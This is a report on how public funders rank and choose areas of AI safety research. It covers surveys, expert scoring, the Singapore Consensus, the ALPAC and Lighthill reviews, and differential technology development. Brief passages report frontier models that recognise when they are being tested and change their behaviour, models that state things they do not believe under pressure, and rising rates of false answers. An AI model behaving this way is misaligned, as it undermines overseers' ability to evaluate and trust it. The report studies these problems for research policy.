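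Opinion surveys reach many more people, who have usually had less time to think. Three American surveys from 2025 bear on research priorities. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, published *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. The Pew Research Center compared the views of the public and specialists in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*. The table compares them with a question about safety research from the survey by Grace and colleagues.

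| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers in the whole survey | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | 70% said more or much more |
| Gallup | About 3,100 US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules, 9% speed |
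| Pew | 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts | How concerned are you about particular effects of AI? | On bias, 55% of both groups were extremely or very concerned; on job losses, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The share of researchers who wanted to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in the 2016 survey to 69% in the 2022 survey. But respondents did not have to say what society should give up in return, so they could want more safety research, more medical AI and more work on bias all at once. Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Gallup did mention slower development as a trade-off and still found a large majority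 for safety rules, but "safety and data security" covers risks as different as stolen passwords and human extinction.

Expert opinion is also less "tutored", in Kitcher's sense, than one might expect. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central argument in the field, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The experts least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about such ideas. The survey does not show whether they would keep their opinions after studying the arguments.

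The surveys give a government fairly good grounds for spending more on safety and for treating bias as a serious concern. They do not show how to divide money between the two, because respondents were not asked to choose between them. A better survey would describe what each area of research could achieve, then have respondents divide a fixed sum among the areas before and after discussing it with others.

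## How have areas of AI research been scored, and how reliable are the scores?

People who want to rank areas of research usually ask experts to score them, because opinion surveys are little help to a funder deciding which area to support first. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed criteria for all of science in 1963. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, scored ten areas of AI research in 2020, and a think tank surveyed specialists on 105 narrower areas in 2025. The results overlap in places but depend a good deal on who gives the scores and how the scores are combined.

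### Weinberg's criteria

American government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963) expected this growth to stop, which would force a choice between fields as different as oceanography and particle physics. He thought scientists should work out how to choose before congressional committees did it for them.

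His internal criteria concern how well scientists do the research. Is the field ripe for progress, and are the people in it competent? Only specialists can answer. The external criteria concern why anyone should do it at all, and there are three of them:

- A field has technological merit if a worthwhile technology needs it.
- It has scientific merit if it illuminates the sciences around it.
- It has social merit if it serves human welfare and values.

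Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight because he thought society didn't owe support to good scientists any more than to good musicians. He applied these criteria only to expensive research, so a small project could fail all three and still deserve money if the field was ready for progress and the researchers were good.

He then compared five fields. He rated molecular biology highly on everything, gave it an A+ for scientific merit, and wanted it to have as much public money as it could absorb. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but he found it remote from the other sciences and its bearing on welfare and technology "essentially nil". He thought nuclear energy deserved strong support. The behavioural sciences mattered to every part of life, but their practitioners did not seem to know how to approach the important problems. He had the most doubts about sending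 people into space, which he thought remote from human affairs and the rest of science.

Sixty years later, Weinberg's grades have a mixed record. He was right about molecular biology. But he also thought engineers could develop breeder reactors that would tap enough energy for millions of years, and that this would take ten or fifteen years and a tenth of the effort going into crewed spaceflight. Such reactors still supply very little of the world's electricity. Weinberg ran a nuclear laboratory and admitted that he was "not unbiased" about this field.

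People who agreed on the criteria could still disagree on the grades. In *Two Open Letters* (1964), Weinberg argued about high-energy physics with Victor Weisskopf, who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN. Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria and even Weinberg's definition of scientific merit, but he thought the structure of the proton was at the centre of science because all matter depends on it. Weinberg replied that few other sciences needed the answer, whereas in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom had been holding up physics and chemistry. They meant different things by "remote", and each gave the higher grade to the field his own laboratory worked in.

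Weinberg had seen this problem in the expert panels that advised the government, where "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Specialists in a field would always recommend more money for it. He proposed adding people from neighbouring fields to each panel, because they would understand the work without having the same stake in it. None of the AI exercises described below did exactly this.

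### Critch's ten areas

Critch published his scores to help students and researchers who wanted to move into work that would reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, a goal he calls existential safety. He scores each area out of ten for its helpfulness to that goal and for its educational value, meaning how much a person learns from it about the risk. He also scores how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores "entirely subjective".

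The two totals on the right of the table are calculated from Critch's scores. They are not his own ranking, because he did not combine his columns.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) | Helpfulness + 2020 neglect | With educational value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability (holding people responsible for what AI does) | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 | 18 |
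| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (in which rewards guide the training) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
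| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Without educational value, accountability ranks first and interpretability second. With it, interpretability ranks first and accountability falls to fourth, behind agent foundations and computational social choice. The order therefore depends on how much weight educational value gets, which Critch never specified. If it counts *w* times as much as each of the other two columns, accountability scores 15 + 3*w* and interpretability 14 + 6*w*, so interpretability leads accountability once *w* is more than a third. Agent foundations, with 11 + 8*w*, overtakes both when *w* is more than 1.5. A student choosing a thesis might well give educational value that much weight, but a government funding research for its results would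 give it much less.

Another drawback of adding the scores is that neglect can make up for a lack of usefulness. Agent foundations scores only 3 for helpfulness but ranks above human-robot interaction, which scores 6, because hardly anyone works on it. Multiplying the two scores instead ties these areas at 24 and keeps accountability, interpretability and computational social choice in the top three places, with 56, 48 and 35. The bottom two areas also stay at the bottom under either rule, so the top and bottom of the ranking depend less on the choice of rule than the middle does.

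The helpfulness scores depend on a theory about politics. Critch thinks that technical research helps most when it prepares for what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on companies to make AI behave in certain ways. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily if researchers have already published a partial solution. This is why fairness and accountability score well. Robustness and preference learning score badly because companies need both to sell products and will pay for them anyway. Someone who thought the main danger was a single system pursuing the wrong goal, rather than society's failure to govern many systems, would score several areas very differently.

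Critch's forecasts of neglect are easier to compare with events, although 2030 is still some years away and he gave no unit for neglect. He was clearly right about preference learning. Companies now routinely train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, a method that became standard after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Interpretability research has also grown as he expected, and several leading companies have teams working on it. The usual statistics do not show how much it has grown.

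Agent foundations has probably become more neglected than he forecast. He credited about half the world's progress in the area to one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. He also forecast that multi-agent work would have zero neglect, which looks right for building such systems but wrong for making them safe. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, discussed below, describes safe practice as less settled for systems of many agents than for single agents.

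### The 2025 survey of specialists

One person's scores can be eccentric, so it seems better to survey more people. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, grouped into 20 categories. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, led the project and invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, of whom 53 rated at least one area.

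Respondents rated their agreement with two statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The two averages multiplied together give a "promise" score:

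promise = mean importance × mean tractability.

The highest possible score is 25. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The table shows the top five, the bottom three and two in between, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
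| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Access control and hardening of interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
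| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 74 | Theory of why oversized models still learn well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical testing and monitoring scored well above theory. This pattern is more believable than the order of individual areas because it recurs across many of them. The top area's rank rests on three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of those raters had answered 4, the area would have scored 19.83 and come third, and if they had answered 3, it would have come sixth. The sixth-placed area, finding harmful abilities that a model has but does not show in tests, has a more reliable score of 18.59, from sixteen people who mostly agreed.

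The specialists disagreed widely about some areas. For building verifiable and robust AI architectures, the standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings) was about 1.7 points on a scale spanning only four points, compared with about half a point for finding hidden abilities. The area's average importance rating was 3.9, but some respondents thought it vital and others thought it close to useless. A funder might reasonably respond to such a split by paying for a small trial, since the average alone would leave the area in the middle of the list.

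The survey also had Weinberg's panel problem. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who were first author on an important paper in each area, and asked them to rate only what they knew. This is sensible if the aim is informed answers, but it means that different people rated different areas, and many presumably rated their own. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how much this mattered. One of the headline findings, that 52 of the 53 respondents thought at least one area was both important and tractable, is less impressive as a result. Self-interest cannot explain all the scores, though, because the few people who rated the theory of deep learning were probably specialists in it, and they gave it low marks.

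More seriously, 29 areas have no score because too few people rated them. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, even though the organisers approached 45 more experts to fill gaps. Tests of how well AI can automate AI research, which matter for any policy on self-improving systems, also have no score. Accountability, which comes first on one reading of Critch's table, is absent from this ranking. A reader who looked only at the published list could easily mistake a missing score for a low one.

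The survey's wording also affected the results. Respondents who strongly agreed that an area would significantly reduce risk could have meant a reduction of 5% or of 50%, so the scores do not measure how much risk each dollar would remove. The limits of $10 million and two years count against slow or expensive work. Access control has one of the highest importance ratings but comes 44th because respondents doubted that so little money would help. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately for funders with larger budgets. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a later exercise by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, avoids this problem by giving separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness instead of multiplying ratings together. Many of its most important items were also among the hardest to carry out.

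The survey and Critch's table agree less than the names of their research areas suggest. Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 as a single area. The survey split it up, ranking the validation and application of interpretability methods 13th but the analysis of features and circuits 60th. Critch gave multi-agent learning 2 for helpfulness, while three of the survey's top eleven areas concern systems of several agents. But Critch was scoring research on how to build such systems, and the survey covered testing and securing them. The two also addressed different scales of harm, with the survey considering disasters that kill 100 people and Critch considering extinction.

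### The Singapore Consensus

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, looked for research priorities that many researchers could accept, without scoring them. An eight-member committee wrote the first draft by merging the International AI Safety Report with research agendas from companies, governments and universities. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore in April 2025, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. Participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

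The 2025 edition divides technical safety research into three groups. Risk assessment covers ways of measuring how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when they go wrong. The edition excludes research on AI policy and on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

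Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the document after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. They made societal resilience, formerly a topic within control, a fourth group. It covers monitoring AI across society, responding to incidents, and building institutions for AI agents. They argued that preventing harm inside the model was not enough, because misuse and malfunctions had increased. They also gave more attention to models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, and to systems that undermine their own oversight. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

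Neither edition ranks areas as the survey does. O'Brien and colleagues say they did their survey partly because the 2025 edition and similar overviews describe the field without ranking its areas. The 2026 edition calls some priorities "critical" in light of recent events and lists the most urgent research under seven policy headings, from cyber attacks to loss of control. But it does not rank the headings or divide any money among them.

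This restraint probably helped rival companies and countries to sign up. It also limits what a funder can learn, because adding a topic is easier than dropping one when a draft needs broad consent. The choice of headings still favours some concerns, since child safety and mental health each have a heading in 2026 but discrimination does not.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that more research is sometimes the wrong thing to fund, which none of the scores take into account. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that the main obstacle to protecting children from sexual abuse images is getting companies to adopt common standards. Weinberg had argued in a 1964 sequel that applied research should compete with other ways of reaching the same goal. For example, a government that wanted to slow population growth in India should compare fertility studies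 with handing out existing contraceptives, not with studying the genetic code. By the same reasoning, a ministry should compare a new detection tool with the cost of making companies use the old ones.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

All these rankings rest on the assumption that progress in a safety area makes people safer. But a single result can also help companies build more powerful systems or sell them sooner. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cover only research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", where "merely" implies that some research does both.

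One respondent worried that research in the survey's first-placed area, forecasting new abilities, would also speed up the development of those abilities. Earlier forecasting research had already had this effect. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) studied how performance depends on a model's size and the amount of its training data. DeepMind used the results to train a model that outperformed its previous one at a quarter of the size and with the same amount of computation. Regulators can also use this kind of research to anticipate what next year's models will be able to do.

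Preference learning has a similar history. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop this technique, which trains language models on human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique made models more polite and less likely to produce abuse, and also much easier to sell.

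Critch had this effect in mind when he gave preference learning 1 out of 10. He holds that progress in alignment, as researchers usually define it, brings powerful systems into use sooner and so leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. Wider deployment could also outweigh a method's safety benefit. Suppose a new method cuts the chance of a serious accident by 30% for each system, and the added confidence leads companies to deploy 50% more systems. The expected number of accidents would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). If deployment grew by only 20%, it would fall by 16%.

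Bengio and colleagues agree with Critch about the mechanism but see it as an advantage. They describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so research on these problems enables innovation as well as protecting people. The disagreement is about whether companies would wait for the research before deploying their systems. If they would deploy anyway, safety research makes each system safer and barely speeds up deployment. If customers or regulators would have held them back, the research brings deployment forward. Competition between companies makes deploying anyway more likely in most cases, but probably not for uses such as medicine, where buyers demand evidence of safety.

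In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tried to measure how much safety tests overlap with tests of general ability. They combined each of dozens of language models' scores on standard ability tests into one number, with weights that captured most of the differences between the models, and compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. Scores on many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, followed that number closely, but measures of bias and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could present ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety, and they wanted researchers to favour tests that a larger model would not pass automatically.

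Later work partly supports them. Some of the same researchers built the *MASK* honesty benchmark (2025), which checks what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests that researchers can measure a safety property separately from ability. Newer models are not automatically more truthful either. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1, although o3 also answered more of the questions correctly.

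Other results suggest that a link between safety and ability isn't always suspicious. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that letting reasoning models use more computation before answering made many attacks on them less successful, even without training against those attacks. There were exceptions, but where the effect held, the models did become safer. A correlation between safety and ability is therefore poor evidence that a safety problem is unreal, but better evidence about whether it is neglected. If companies will solve a problem while making their models more capable, public money would do more good elsewhere.

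Correlations of this sort have also become harder to interpret since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. The testing company Apollo Research noticed so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not treat its own results as reliable evidence of alignment. A more capable model might therefore score better on a safety test because it has recognised the test, and neither Ren's method nor an expert's rating would distinguish this from a real improvement in safety.

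A funder could separately score how much each area speeds up capability research, but the score would vary within areas as well as between them. Critch, for example, thinks that applying theorems from agent foundations to interpretability, fairness or accountability would probably do good, while using them to speed up machine learning in general might not. A theorem's value therefore depends on who uses it and for what. A grant committee has some influence over this through its choice of whom to fund and on what conditions, but much less once the result is public.

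## What has public money achieved by favouring or cutting areas of AI research?

Governments have twice withdrawn money from a large area of AI research after outside experts found its results disappointing. American agencies cut machine translation after a report in 1966, and British funders lost faith in much of AI after another in 1973. Both reports were right about much of what they criticised, and some of the damage came from cuts that neither had recommended. Because both fields later flourished, people often cite these cases as proof that officials cannot identify which research will fail.

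### Machine translation in the United States

By the early 1960s the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about ten years. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories to advise them. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, is usually called the ALPAC report, after the committee's initials.

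The committee accepted that a field could justify public support if it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's work, or if it promised early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. It applied the second standard to translation because the agencies had mostly wanted practical results. In Weinberg's terms, it judged translation by technological rather than scientific merit.

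It found little need for machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The Air Force paid more for machine translations corrected by people ($36 per 1,000 Russian words) than for work by outside human translators ($33). The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that experts judged better. Readers of physics papers were 21% slower with uncorrected machine translations than with human ones, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

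The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody would soon. It saw no reason "to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees with the committee that the translations were poor and had not justified their cost. But he thinks its figure of $20 million for ten years of research was too high, because it included computer equipment, work abroad and even the committee's own expenses. He estimates $12–13 million. He also criticises the committee for comparing systems that worked on unprepared text with a 1954 demonstration built to handle a small set of sentences. His most serious complaint is that the committee considered only American scientists and officials who needed Russian documents, and ignored businesses that would need to sell their products in other languages.

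Public funding for machine translation in the United States soon disappeared. Nelson (1967) listed only a few American institutions still working in the field, and thought the report might give it "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Slocum (1985), in *A Survey of Machine Translation*, counts three government-funded projects left in the United States by 1973 and none by late 1975. The report was not the only cause. Hutchins notes that projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before it appeared, and that Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963.

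Pierce's committee had not wanted to abandon research on language. The Academy worried that readers would think otherwise, so it added a letter in which Pierce proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. According to Slocum, the agencies made the cuts but did not provide the increase. Slocum recalls in his memoir *Later Years* that funding for language processing in general also fell, and that researchers in the wider field blamed their colleagues in translation. When he presented a paper on translation in 1980, a married couple in the audience screamed at him for the whole question period.

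The strongest evidence against the committee's verdict comes from users of machine translation. The Georgetown system stayed in service at Oak Ridge National Laboratory until at least 1979. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, reports that scientists there and at Euratom, the European nuclear research body, preferred machine translation when they could choose, presumably because they cared more about getting a paper quickly than about its English. But Troike also calls the funding cut timely, because the existing programmes had already done most of what was possible at the time.

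Later history mostly supports him. Reliable general translation came only after researchers stopped writing grammatical rules by hand and trained systems on large collections of translated text, which began in earnest in the late 1980s. Nobody in 1966 had the text or the computing power for this. But translation research eventually had a benefit no committee could have foreseen. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and tested it mainly on translation.

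### Lighthill's three categories

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. The American AI researcher John McCarthy explains in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Brian Flowers, the head of the council, asked for an outside review to help it decide. The reviewer was Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

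Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** Machines take over practical tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech or working out chemical structures.
- **B, the bridge, or building robots.** Machines and programs mimic human abilities, such as conversation or chess, without doing a useful job.
- **C, computer studies of the central nervous system.** Researchers build models of how humans and animals see, remember and use language, and compare them with experiments.

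Lighthill thought that automation and the study of the nervous system had clear aims and a respectable record, though both had disappointed their researchers. He believed that the bridge category deserved money only if it supplied ideas to the other two, and that it was failing to do so.

Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* options at each of *r* steps, there are *n*ʳ possible sequences. With ten options, five steps give 100,000 sequences and ten steps give 10 billion, so a faster computer soon runs into the same difficulty. A program can avoid most of the search if somebody tells it which options look promising, but then much of the intelligence comes from the programmer. Chess programs, for example, judged positions using a formula devised by people, and after 25 years of work they played like a decent club player. Lighthill admired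 a program by Terry Winograd that could discuss and move blocks on an imaginary table, but he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent it from being extended to a much larger world.

He forecast that over the next 25 years automation would move closer to engineering, and the study of the nervous system closer to psychology and biology. He expected the bridge category to lose prestige and then money, and AI to split up. He reported a general view that systems able to learn for themselves across a wide range of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate beyond that.

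The council published several replies with the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the letter B should stand for basic research. Such research aimed to find general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not any animal or factory used them, and it had already produced programming languages that Lighthill praised. Donald Michie of Edinburgh objected that Lighthill had put computer chess in B and robot parcel-packing in A, so that B contained whatever had no obvious application. But Sutherland conceded that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of it was seven years behind the American laboratories. He wanted the council to buy the American computer and support a few able people for five to seven years, rather than spend £1 million on basic AI research at once.

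Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, thought nobody could have a coherent policy about AI because the label covered such a mixed set of activities. He warned that a funding council would penalise sound attempts to make computers do new things if it decided AI was bad, and would waste a lot of money if it decided AI was good.

British academics and the council lost confidence in AI as a whole for almost a decade, although Lighthill had supported two of his three categories and had not proposed any budget. The government stopped funding AI at most universities. Work ended on Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Large sums returned only in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a response to Japanese plans for advanced computers. The government contributed about £200 million to the programme, and some of the money paid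 for AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

### What became of the three categories

Automation did better than Lighthill expected. He thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. By 1997, 25 years after he wrote, banks had machines that read handwritten cheques and shops sold dictation software. That year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, using very fast search and a formula for judging positions that experts had helped to tune. Lighthill had described this method correctly but underestimated how well it would work.

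Models of the nervous system advanced too, and some proved useful in engineering. Artificial neural networks, which borrow loosely from the brain, became much more popular after 1986, when researchers including Geoffrey Hinton published a practical way to train networks with several layers. Hinton had studied at Edinburgh under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another of the scientists who replied to Lighthill, and spent most of his career in North America.

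The bridge category, B, is harder to judge. Lighthill was right that robots would struggle with ordinary objects for decades and that no general-purpose system would arrive before 2000. He was also right about the methods of 1972, since hand-written logic and worlds of toy blocks never led to general intelligence. But the main product of frontier AI companies is now a program that can converse and solve problems in many fields. They built it with neural networks, so an idea from his category C achieved the goal of category B and is now used for much of the work in category A. Even with good scores, a funder who had scored the three categories separately would have missed this connection.

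### How much foresight did the judges have?

Pierce's committee and Lighthill judged existing methods well, and their pessimism about general systems proved correct for at least twenty years. They were much worse at imagining what might replace those methods, which is a reason to give cuts an end date. Withholding large grants for machine translation for ten years was defensible in 1966, but the stigma was not, because it drove students away from the subject and discouraged people from noticing when conditions changed. Sutherland's proposal to support a few good people for several years would have cost little and preserved the expertise.

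Two cases aren't enough to show how often such judgements are right. We remember these two because their fields later became important. If a review ended support for a hopeless area, there may be nobody left to criticise the decision. Nor does anyone know what the cancelled projects would have found, or what other scientists did with the money. Other countries provide a rough comparison. Europe and Japan continued to fund machine translation, and the United States continued to fund AI, but none of them produced a general system in the 1970s or 1980s. The cuts probably delayed the main breakthroughs very little, though Hutchins thinks they damaged American work on languages other than English.

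Generous public funding can also fail. Japan spent about 54 billion yen between 1982 and 1992 on its Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build a new kind of computer for logical reasoning. The project trained many researchers, but its machines had little commercial success, and ordinary computers soon overtook them.

### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Pierce and Lighthill asked whether research would work, but a funder worried about catastrophe must also ask whether a protective technology will arrive before the danger it protects against. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people try to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He called this policy differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could suppress a useful technology forever,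 but thought that people might still change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he wanted defences against tiny self-copying machines in place before many groups could build them as weapons.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into advice for research funders in *Differential Technology Development*. They wanted funders to consider how technologies affect each other instead of assessing each one alone, and they identified three ways in which one technology can reduce the risk from another:

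- A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as when a training method makes a model refuse to help with weapons.
- A defensive technology limits the harm from outside, as when a program repairs software before intruders can exploit it.
- A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, as a specialised medical system might do in place of a more powerful general one.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for "d/acc", chiefly meaning defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". He wanted faster progress on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. His reasons were partly political. A ban needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that authority may become dangerous, whereas a vaccine protects people without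 anybody having to decide who is trustworthy. His approach therefore relies less than Bostrom's on holding back technology.

### A numerical example

Suppose that over the next ten years somebody will develop a cheap program for attacking hospital computers, and somebody else will develop a reliable defence. The chance of a disaster is 10% in each year when only the attack exists, and 1% in each year when both exist.

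| Attack arrives after | Defence arrives after | Chance of a disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 years | 29% |
| 4 years | 6 years | 22% |
| 4 years | 4 years | 6% |
| 7 years | 4 years | 3% |

In the top row, hospitals spend three years without protection and three with it, so the chance of escaping disaster is 0.9³ × 0.99³, or about 71%. In the bottom row, the two inventions swap places. Society still has both after seven years, but the risk is only about a tenth as large. In the top row, bringing the defence forward by one year, from seven to six, cuts the risk by seven percentage points. Once the defence arrives no later than the attack, making it earlier doesn't reduce the risk further. If the attack arrives after seven years, the risk is 3% whether the defence arrives after four years or seven.

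*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats the creation of an AI far more capable than people as a single risky event, so safety research finished afterwards may be too late. McAleese guesses that such a system would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if created today, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point, though he calls both figures very uncertain. If they were right, the risk from a system created in ten years would be 40%, or 30% if alignment research went twice as fast.

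In McAleese's model, delay is worthwhile only while it adds less than about one percentage point a year to other risks that such a system could have prevented. Natural dangers such as asteroids pose a risk of about 0.0001% a year, which is far too small to matter. Engineered diseases or nuclear war could matter much more.

### Three objections

The example assumes that a funder can tell an attack from a defence in advance. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, explain why this is hard. Even the present effects of AI are difficult to measure, because they are spread unevenly across society and mixed with the effects of other changes, and future effects are harder still. The possible benefits they list include AI that searches chemical compounds for new drugs, and the dangers include AI that works out genetic sequences for more harmful viruses. The research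 behind the two may overlap considerably. This objection applies most to general methods and least to things like vaccines and air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons, so it is a reason to favour specific protections over broad fields that merely sound safe.

Companies may also offset public funding by cutting their own. Suppose a government gives $10 million for research on monitoring AI systems, and companies that would have done the same work cut their budgets by $6 million and spend the money on training larger models. Safety research then gains only $4 million, while capability research gains $6 million. A funder can reduce this effect by choosing work that companies have little reason to pay for, which is why Critch's scores included neglect. But companies can respond to any grant, and outsiders can rarely tell what they would have done without it.

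Finally, the favoured work may also bring the danger closer. In the hospital example, suppose a grant brings the defence forward by a year, but its published results bring the attack forward by a year too. Hospitals still spend three years unprotected, and the chance of disaster rises slightly, from 29% to 30%. In McAleese's model, if alignment research went twice as fast but also made powerful AI arrive in five years instead of ten, the risk would be back at 40%. Funders should ask how much a project changes the gap between danger and defence. They can't answer this precisely, but asking at least gives them a reason to mark down projects that advance both at the same speed.

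### Current programmes

Britain has the clearest examples of public money for AI safety research. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million with contributions from partners including OpenAI and Microsoft. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. One aim was to attract researchers from neighbouring subjects such as complexity theory and economics. Projects funded in 2026 have had little time to produce results, so the main achievement so far has been to bring more people into the field.

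The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research in Britain, has given £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and proves that the risk is below an agreed limit. ARIA later shifted the programme towards mathematical tools and away from training specialised models, because private companies' general models were improving so quickly. The change was sensible, but it shows that private progress can overtake a public plan within two years.

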